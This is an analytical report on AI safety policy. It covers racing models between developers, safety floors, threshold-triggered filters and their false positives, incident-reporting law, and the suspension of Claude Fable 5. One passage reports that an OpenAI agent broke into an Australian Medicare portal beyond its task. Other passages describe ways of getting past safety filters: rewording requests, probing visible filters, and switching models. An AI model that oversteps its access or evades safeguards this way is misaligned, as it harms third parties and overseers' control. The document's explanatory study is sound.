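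The cutoff is rather high from the viewpoint of anyone outside the two firms. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year and 39% over five years. Firms facing slightly less danger would still prefer to race, because the model assumes they care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to society.

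Even if both firms prefer pacing, each must choose its strategy in light of the other's. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly at strategies that depend only on the current safety level and the firms' current capabilities. They find that pacing can be an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and that racing can be one when it is at most (1 − g)α.

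The hazard must be higher for a leading firm to slow down when its rival never will than when both slow down together. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but is harmed less by its rival's. If the leader slows down alone, it loses that growth and its rival keeps catching up.

The following table uses the illustrative numbers α = 0.3, β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, and gives values per unit of current annual profit.

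| Hazard above the safety level | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Both |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Both |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Pacing |

Between 0.10 and 0.15, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle region, using different parameters, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. This loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. If the firms had started level, pacing permanently would have given each of them 0.4.

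A public threshold might help most in this region, although the model doesn't include one. If both firms would prefer to slow down as long as they believed the other would too, an agreed threshold could give them a shared expectation about when to do it. It would help much less when the hazard is low, because each firm would rather race whatever the other does.

The threat of racing can also sustain an agreement. If firms can base their strategies on past behaviour, both can pace until one of them breaks the agreement, and then race forever. This works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that level, the threat isn't credible, because racing would do too much harm to the firm that carried it out. Anthropic's old footnote was a mild version of such a threat.

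Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some parameters, there is an equilibrium in which two firms take turns to develop dangerously and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. Regulators who allow rivals to coordinate on safety should therefore check that the firms have agreed to stay within the safety level.

### Late starts and hidden models

Firms that are tied with each other but far above the safety level will race, even if they would have paced from a safer starting point. Otherwise they would have to pause until safety caught up, and in the meantime their profits would not grow and they would still face the hazard from their existing models. If the wait is long enough, they lose more by pausing than they gain.

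With a hazard of 0.12 and the other values from the table, tied firms will wait at most about seven months for safety to catch up. If they start at the safety level and race for about seven months, they will be far enough ahead of it to need a wait that long. If the threshold triggers any later, neither firm will want to comply, so in this model a safety buffer makes compliance more likely as well as reducing the danger directly.

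Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that a firm keeps to itself for a while. They assume that a new capability affects profits and the hazard, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't close by racing later, so longer lags make cheating more attractive. When the hazard is too low for pacing, pacing fails however short the lag is. When the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any lag. In between, provided the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag.

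That maximum lag depends heavily on the hazard. With the table's other numbers, pacing survives a lag of up to about 3.2 years if the hazard is 0.12, but only about three months if it is 0.102. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company's partners did. A six-week lag would matter in this example only if the hazard were barely above the cutoff, though nobody knows the real parameters.

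Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI will do this only to a limited extent, because it will mainly study model misbehaviour. To reassure a rival, evaluators would also have to report how capable the unreleased models are.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.04. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with the gap, since patient firms care more about the larger dangers later in a race. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, even safety research that advances almost as fast as racing firms do doesn't rule out the racing equilibrium.

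Two of the model's assumptions probably matter a lot. The first is that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, whereas a real developer can move staff to safety work during a pause. If pausing speeds up safety, it is more attractive than the model implies. The second is that there are only two firms. A pause benefits the two leaders less if a third company can overtake them, which is the situation Anthropic described when it dropped its pledge. The model supports Anthropic's claim that pausing alone can be pointless, but it also shows that a rival won't necessarily keep racing.

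### Weak rules that lower safety

Developers also share safety work with the firms that build products on their models, and a threshold for one can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular field. A regulator first sets safety floors, the minimum levels of safety that one or both firms must meet. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, after which the deployer can improve it further or walk away.

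In the simplest version of the model, revenue is proportional to the product's final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer and deployer split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Requiring the deployer to reach 0.49 lowers the total to 0.49, even though the product was already safer than that. The developer knows the deployer must meet the requirement, so it adds nothing and the deployer adds the full 0.49.

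The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the deployer's falls from 0.19 to about 0.005. The deployer stays in the market because a tiny profit is better than none. Other floors give these results, again with an equal split:

| Floor on the deployer | Safety the developer adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
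| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A very low floor has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce the product's safety, and the lowest of these reduce it the most. Floors above 0.5 improve safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get some of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which customers value performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the floor was weak and applied mostly to the deployer.

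Floors on both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Each firm benefits from the other's safety work, but without a rule neither can trust the other to do more than is in its own interest. The floors commit both firms to doing more. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

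*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer and several competing deployers, and finds that minimum safety levels for either the developer or the deployers increase investment in safety rather than backfiring. Strict levels, however, reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The models also differ in the order of events. In Tsoy's, the developer invests in safety before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge for some of that investment.

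Neither model has been tested against data, and Tsoy's covers everyday errors such as toxic answers rather than catastrophes. The backfiring result still matters for deciding where to place a threshold. The EU puts most of its systemic-risk duties on the original developer, so it mostly avoids the arrangement that backfires. A rule that covered only the hospitals or banks using AI would be much closer to that arrangement.

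### Red lines between states

A government can impose floors on firms in its own country, but no one can impose them on two rival states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If they do, β is close to α in a military contest where one state's gain is almost entirely the other's loss. Near-equal rivals in such a contest would lose almost nothing by slowing down together, because neither would fall behind, but either would still lose as much as ever by slowing down alone.

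For example, if α is 0.3, β is 0.28 and g is 0.5, pacing can be an equilibrium at any hazard above 0.01, and racing can be an equilibrium at any hazard up to 0.15. Between those values, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. This range is much wider than it was for the two firms in the earlier example.

Some proposals rely on threats instead of trust. Fudenberg and Koh cite two, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026), in which the United States and China could sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. The threat would work as a threshold trigger if both states knew which development would lead the other to carry it out.

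The argument for such a red line is that it removes the incentive to race. Suppose a state would gain 100 by completing a forbidden project and lose 50 if a rival sabotaged it. The state should give up the project if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. Sabotage can also take away a lead that a state built in secret, which the threat of racing can't do, but it is less effective once the state has copied the finished model to other sites.

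The threat also has to be worth carrying out. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded, an attack has an 80% chance of stopping it, and the attack would cost the rival 20 in retaliation and other damage. If p is the probability that the project has crossed the line, attacking is worthwhile when

p × 0.8 × 100 > 20,

that is, when p is above 25%. The rival would attack even if the project probably hadn't crossed the line.

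An unclear line makes this much more dangerous. If a third of the projects that look suspicious from outside have crossed the line, the rival will attack all of them, and two-thirds of its attacks will target projects that haven't. The rival may also attack early if it expects the target to become harder to hit. For example, if moving the computers underground would cut an attack's chance of success from 80% to 40%, the rival would need to be 50% sure that the project had crossed the line to attack after the move, but only 25% sure to attack before it. Investors have a similar reason to leave a fund before a rule can stop them from withdrawing.

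Concealment can bring about the attack that a state is trying to avoid. Suppose a rival initially sees a 30% chance that the state's project has crossed the threshold, and its intelligence services would detect 90% of such projects, without false alarms. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 4%, and the rival has no reason to attack. If better concealment cuts the detection rate to 20%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 25.5%. The rival then attacks despite having found no evidence, so a state that never crossed the threshold can be attacked because it hid its work.

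These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a threat of sabotage is likely to be stabilising only when states can see enough of each other's projects. That favours a compute threshold over a capability threshold, because large data centres are hard to hide. However, compute is a less reliable measure of the capabilities that a rival fears.

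## What safeguards triggered by a threshold do to users

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, most users notice only the filter that follows. The filter has to find a few dangerous requests among a very large number of ordinary ones, and most of its mistakes affect people who meant no harm.

### From a designation to the user's screen

OpenAI had to add safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex when it designated the model High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes these safeguards for developers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and uses classifiers to send high-risk requests to the fallback model, GPT-5.2.

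A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer picks the score that triggers the safeguard. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

The effect of a flag depends on which product the person is using. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request to Claude Fable 5 goes automatically to a Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. In the programming interface, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although the deployer can set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a blocked request returns the same status code as a successful one, so a deployer whose software checks only for errors could mistake a refusal for a finished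 answer.

OpenAI says in a help page for GPT-5.6 that an account with many recent requests that look risky may face extra checks on every request, whatever the subject. The checks are temporary, but new activity of the same kind extends them.

Deployers can lose access altogether. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models rated High or Critical, allows the company to suspend access when suspicious activity passes a set level. Deployers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. If a deployer labels each customer's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the customer responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it can suspend the whole organisation, so one customer's activity could cut off the model for all 10,000 customers of a software firm.

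### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Suppose 100 out of a million sessions with a model are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flagged sessions are harmless. Any filter for a rare danger has this problem, because even a small error rate applies to a huge number of harmless sessions.

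| Share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmless share of all flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 51% |

Catching every harmful session would barely change these shares, because it would add only five correct flags to the 95. The developer would have to reduce false alarms a hundredfold for about half of the flags to be correct.

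A filter with a 1% false alarm rate may still be worthwhile, even if it flags about 105 harmless sessions for each harmful one it catches. If each false alarm wastes $5 of somebody's time, stopping one harmful session costs about $526. That is cheap if it prevents an attack on a hospital, but expensive if the person would have failed anyway.

A single flag is very weak evidence against a user, and OpenAI tells users that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. Repeated flags may reflect a user's profession more than their intentions. A security engineer, for example, does similar work every day, so whatever triggered the filter on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. If false alarms were random, repeated flags would be much stronger evidence than a single one. With a 1% false alarm rate, three harmless sessions in a row would then all trigger the filter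 only once in a million times.

An average flag rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If security work makes up 1% of sessions and the filter flags half of those sessions and 0.5% of all others, the overall rate is still only about 1%. Long tasks are also more likely to be flagged. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a personal website, points out that an AI agent may call the model hundreds of times in one session. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, a run of 500 calls would have a 39% chance of at least one flag.

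Developers publish only some of the figures needed for this calculation on a real model. OpenAI expected its GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but didn't give a number. Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also gave some evidence of how much they catch. In an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used any of 30 public jailbreaks. But the announcement didn't include estimates of what share of the flags were mistaken or how many sessions were harmful. Anthropic may not know how many were harmful, because a harmful session that passes the filter looks like an ordinary one.

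### GPT-5.3-Codex and trusted access

When GPT-5.3-Codex launched on 5 February 2026, paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming. OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let people automate its use at scale (Fortune, 2026).

When OpenAI began rerouting requests, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users. The company promised notices elsewhere within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user reported that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different on 12 February. They switched on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They later wrote that the problem had returned even though they had verified their identity.

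A software fault seems to have caused part of the trouble by flagging some users for cyber abuse by mistake, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it. Users couldn't easily tell whether they had been affected by the fault or by the classifier's ordinary errors, so complaints from that week are poor evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

Affected users could regain access to the model through Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot scheme that OpenAI launched on the same day. Individuals verified their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the scheme by noting that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to break in, and that the wording alone doesn't show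 which.

An identity check helps because it adds information that the request doesn't contain. In the example of a million sessions, suppose verified security professionals account for 4,000 of the 9,999 false alarms and one of the 95 harmful sessions caught. Exempting them would remove 40% of the false alarms and let one more harmful session through. The benefit shrinks if criminals can pass the check or if many honest professionals refuse to take it.

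Some users objected. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a forum discussion, one complained about having to provide a government document and a video selfie on top of paying $2,400 a year. Even with trusted access, OpenAI forbids verified users from creating malware or testing systems without permission. According to the GPT-5.6 help page, a company with access for its own staff can't extend it to its customers, including the users of any security product it sells.

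OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need trusted access, and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. But false alarms continued. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's blog post from April, lists reports of flags on code for logins, network protocols and browser cookies. One person said they had been tidying up the user interface of their own program, with no security work involved. An OpenAI representative said the report would help tune the classifier. These reports show that false alarms affected ordinary programmers, but not how often, since people rarely file a report when the filter works.

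### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. It chose broad filters to release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Complaints began almost immediately. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the research scientist Mike Famulare and others had harmless first messages flagged. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a user who looked for the cause and concluded that the classifier was reacting to material his software attached to every request, including the name of a tool for disease statistics. If he was right, he could have triggered the biology filter without typing anything about biology. This is one user's diagnosis, but a filter could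 plausibly flag people's messages because of the tools they have installed.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects better evidence from several organisations that test AI models. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The safeguards stopped about 35% of the long practical tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, because benchmarks contain more difficult science than ordinary conversations. A biologist would have had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

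A fallback model can recover many of the answers lost to refusals. In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. The filters must have flagged more than a third of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most or all of those correctly. A user with such a question loses little from the fallback, but a deployer who hasn't switched it on gets no answer. Fallback helps less with tasks that are too hard for the weaker model.

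In August, Anthropic said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company has since rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could then get help with laboratory results and symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

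That improvement doesn't mean that 85% of harmless biologists got their access back, because Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the content is outside the subjects that the classifier is supposed to cover. A scientist designing a legitimate drug is working within those subjects, so by this definition the filter is correct to block her. For her, the block is still a false alarm, because no danger is present. Anthropic illustrates how hard the line is to draw with the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

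The definition also affects the figures for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer cyber false positives for the model released in September, partly because users could now search for vulnerabilities, though not develop attacks from them. A developer can reduce false positives by making a classifier more accurate or by permitting more, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

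### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which applied to work on frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or building systems to train a model across many machines. According to the system card's original description, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it answered, or apply a small retrained component. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The system card disclosed the limit, but users would not know when it applied to them.

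Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose systems might be just as dangerous and have weaker safeguards. It was uncertain how severe this risk was. The company also has a commercial interest, and its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson later also cited national security, saying the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

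Critics doubted that slowing down everyone except Anthropic would make AI safer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* suggested that Anthropic intended to protect or entrench its lead. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. This would slow the leader but also help its rivals catch up, including any less careful ones.

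On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic kept the restriction but said it would make it visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and deployers would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard in a statement included in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with very few false positives. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

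Probing works because a notice tells an attacker which attempts failed. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 20 attempts then has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the filter is invisible, the attacker also has to work out which of the 20 answers is sound. Real rewordings are unlikely to be independent, so repeated attempts probably help less than this.

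A developer with a visible filter can compensate by blocking more requests close to the dangerous ones, but this also blocks more harmless work. It can also restrict accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly. If an account loses access after three flags, the attacker's chance of success falls from 64% to 14%, at least until they open another account. Visible filters therefore put pressure on developers to restrict accounts and check identities, which causes problems for security professionals who trigger the filter during legitimate work.

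Hidden limits can also mislead researchers and testers. A researcher who compares two training methods using code from Fable 5 may wrongly conclude that one method is worse if the limit weakened its code. An outside tester could underestimate how well the model does AI research, which is one of the abilities that capability thresholds are meant to track. Researchers whose work was unaffected had no easy way to confirm this, so the limit could damage trust far beyond the 0.03% of traffic it affected.

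Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, even if a visible limit produces more false alarms. Researchers can use another model or discount the result only if they know about the change.

### How users adapt

Rewording a request takes a user almost no effort. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* suggests asking the model to review code for weaknesses "so we can fix them before release", instead of asking it to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's help page also recommends focusing on a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary attack details, though it warns that new wording doesn't change what OpenAI allows. Attackers can follow the same advice, so a filter that relies heavily on stated intentions will mostly catch careless people.

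Users can also move to a weaker model. For some flagged requests, OpenAI offers a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't have the extra checks. This doesn't harm security if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, but the user may get worse work. Moving to a rival's model could matter more, because the rival may have weaker filters and the original developer can no longer monitor what the user does. Nobody can tell from public complaints how common this kind of switching is, because many people who switch won't announce it.

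Some legitimate users go without the model. Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Anthropic later developed a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and it offered eligible Fable 5.1 customers zero retention until that system was ready.

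The clearest evidence of lost work is in biology. Two months after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research and drug development. In June it had claimed that the unfiltered version, Claude Mythos 5, helped its own protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster. If that held elsewhere, laboratories without access would take about ten times as long as trusted partners on the same tasks. But the figure is a claim from a product announcement about what researchers might be missing, and it doesn't measure how much work they lost.

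Anthropic planned a trusted access scheme for a small number of biologists and has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists. Such schemes are likely to favour people at established institutions, who can easily document their work. An independent researcher may have an equally good reason to use the model but find it harder to prove.

### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

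In some ways, filters stop defenders more easily than attackers. Defenders usually work under their own names, have deadlines and don't want to break a provider's rules. An attacker can use several accounts, divide a job into innocent-looking pieces or choose another model. OpenAI expected that different providers would soon offer many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without the developer's filters.

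Attackers may need a lot of time to get past a good filter. Outside testers in Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Defenders can ask for an exemption. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work alongside trusted access, which may make up for some of the disruption.

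The published fallback rates don't separate defenders from attackers, so they don't show which side loses more. Suppose that, without filters, defenders would use a model to fix 1,000 flaws and attackers would use it to exploit 100 others. Filters stop 80% of the attackers' use and 30% of the defenders', which prevents 80 attacks but leaves 300 flaws unfixed. If attackers find and exploit more than 80 of those 300 flaws (about 27%) by other means, the filters are destabilising, assuming that each exploited flaw does the same damage.

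Trusted access could change that result. If it reduced the defenders' loss from 30% to 5%, only 50 flaws would remain unfixed because of the filters. Even if attackers exploited all of them, the filters would prevent more attacks than they caused.

This depends on access reaching the people who maintain vulnerable software. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards only for its existing partners, though it planned to add more. A volunteer who maintained a widely used program but wasn't a partner had to use the model with the safeguards on. Anthropic didn't allow the general version of its model to search for vulnerabilities until Fable 5.1, nearly three months later.

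## Incident reports, pauses and forced withdrawal after release

A model can pass its tests, or be released with filters, and still do something nobody planned for. Some triggers therefore respond to an event instead of a test score. The developer may then have to notify a regulator. The developer may also pause training, or a government may order the model off the market.

### What developers must report, and when

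The EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act all require large developers to report serious incidents, as Business Standard notes. Under the EU act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers must report such incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

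California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours.

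California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the deadline could also run from when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Suppose an engineer sees signs on a Monday that an agent has broken into an outside server, and the company needs three weeks to be sure. Under the New York wording, the report is probably due on Thursday. Under California's, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only after three weeks, and so has five weeks in all to report it. The earlier start gives the authorities more time to act, but more of the reports will turn out to be mistaken.

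None of these clocks runs while the developer is unaware of the incident, so a deadline can't make up for poor monitoring.

### Reasons to look less hard

A developer that reports an incident may face an investigation, legal costs and lost customers. Suppose these cost it R. If it stays silent, there is a chance d that someone else reveals the incident, and then it pays R, a fine F, and an extra cost S because it concealed what it knew. A developer that cares only about these costs reports when

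R < d(R + F + S).

If R is $20 million, F is California's maximum penalty of $1 million and S is zero, the developer reports only if the chance of exposure is above 95%. If concealment would also cost it $30 million in lost trust (S), the cutoff falls to 39%. The figures for R and S are invented, but a fine this small would matter much less than the lost trust.

The developer also decides how hard to look for incidents. If it never finds the incident, nobody can accuse it of concealment, so exposure costs it only R. With a 20% chance of exposure, an incident it doesn't know about costs it $4 million on average, while one it finds and reports costs $20 million. Finding and reporting the incident therefore costs an extra $16 million, plus the cost of the search. A larger fine for concealment wouldn't make this developer look harder, because the fine applies only to incidents it knows about.

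Finding an incident also helps the developer, who can then fix the cause before something worse happens. If that saves the developer more than $16 million plus the cost of the search, even a selfish developer will look. This may well be true of a company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems. But much of the harm from the next incident would fall on outsiders, and the developer has less reason to spend money preventing that harm.

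### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how long each stage of an incident report can take. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

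OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff read it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. On 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

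The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, but it knew for at least the last 29. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have made the email arrive two weeks earlier. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time OpenAI took to find out.

The three laws probably would not have helped Australia. Nobody was hurt, so the breach probably falls outside California's definition, and any report under its law would have gone to state officials. New York's act was not yet in force. OpenAI decided for itself whom to tell and when.

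OpenAI may have been putting off bad news, but the delay doesn't establish that motive. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A company trying to hide the breach could also have chosen not to send the email. But OpenAI began this review after the July break-in at Hugging Face, when outsiders were already examining its agents and exposure had become more likely.

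After OpenAI's disclosure, Australia set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a criminal offence, and Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise. A developer that had never reviewed its old training runs would have avoided this, at least for a while. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach in Australia. That is reassuring to the extent that the search was thorough, but a company's silence provides very little reassurance if it hasn't looked. Regulators who judge developers by the number of incidents they report will tend to punish the ones that search most carefully.

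OpenAI has since changed its practice. Kwon told the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. This let it warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

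### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the Medicare case, a developer took weeks to tell a government about an incident. Three months earlier, the US government had responded to a reported weakness in Claude Fable 5 by ordering Anthropic to cut off many of the model's users at once.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually broad cybersecurity filters. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the filters, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's security team reportedly took the findings to the White House (InfoQ, 2026).

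At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes a script he wrote that sent the model a short message about once a minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

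Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic understood the method to be asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that no developer could prevent every bypass of this kind, so withdrawing a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

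Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the record of other models supports much of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite known universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than a narrow bypass. But the claim is too broad when it covers all releases. A government could reasonably apply a stricter standard to a model with Fable 5's underlying abilities than to a weaker one, and models with no dangerous abilities to unlock wouldn't be affected.

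Anthropic's later tests further weaken the case against Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker gained nothing from this technique. The tests don't show that a different bypass would have been equally harmless, and officials may have been worried on 12 June about what else the method could unlock.

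The government has said little about its reasons. It cited national security authorities, and DW reports that it acted after identifying potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable 5 could return, and wanted this "as soon as possible". According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said after the suspension that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5 was in "alignment" with US interests. None of these statements explains why the bypass was more dangerous than those already known in other models.

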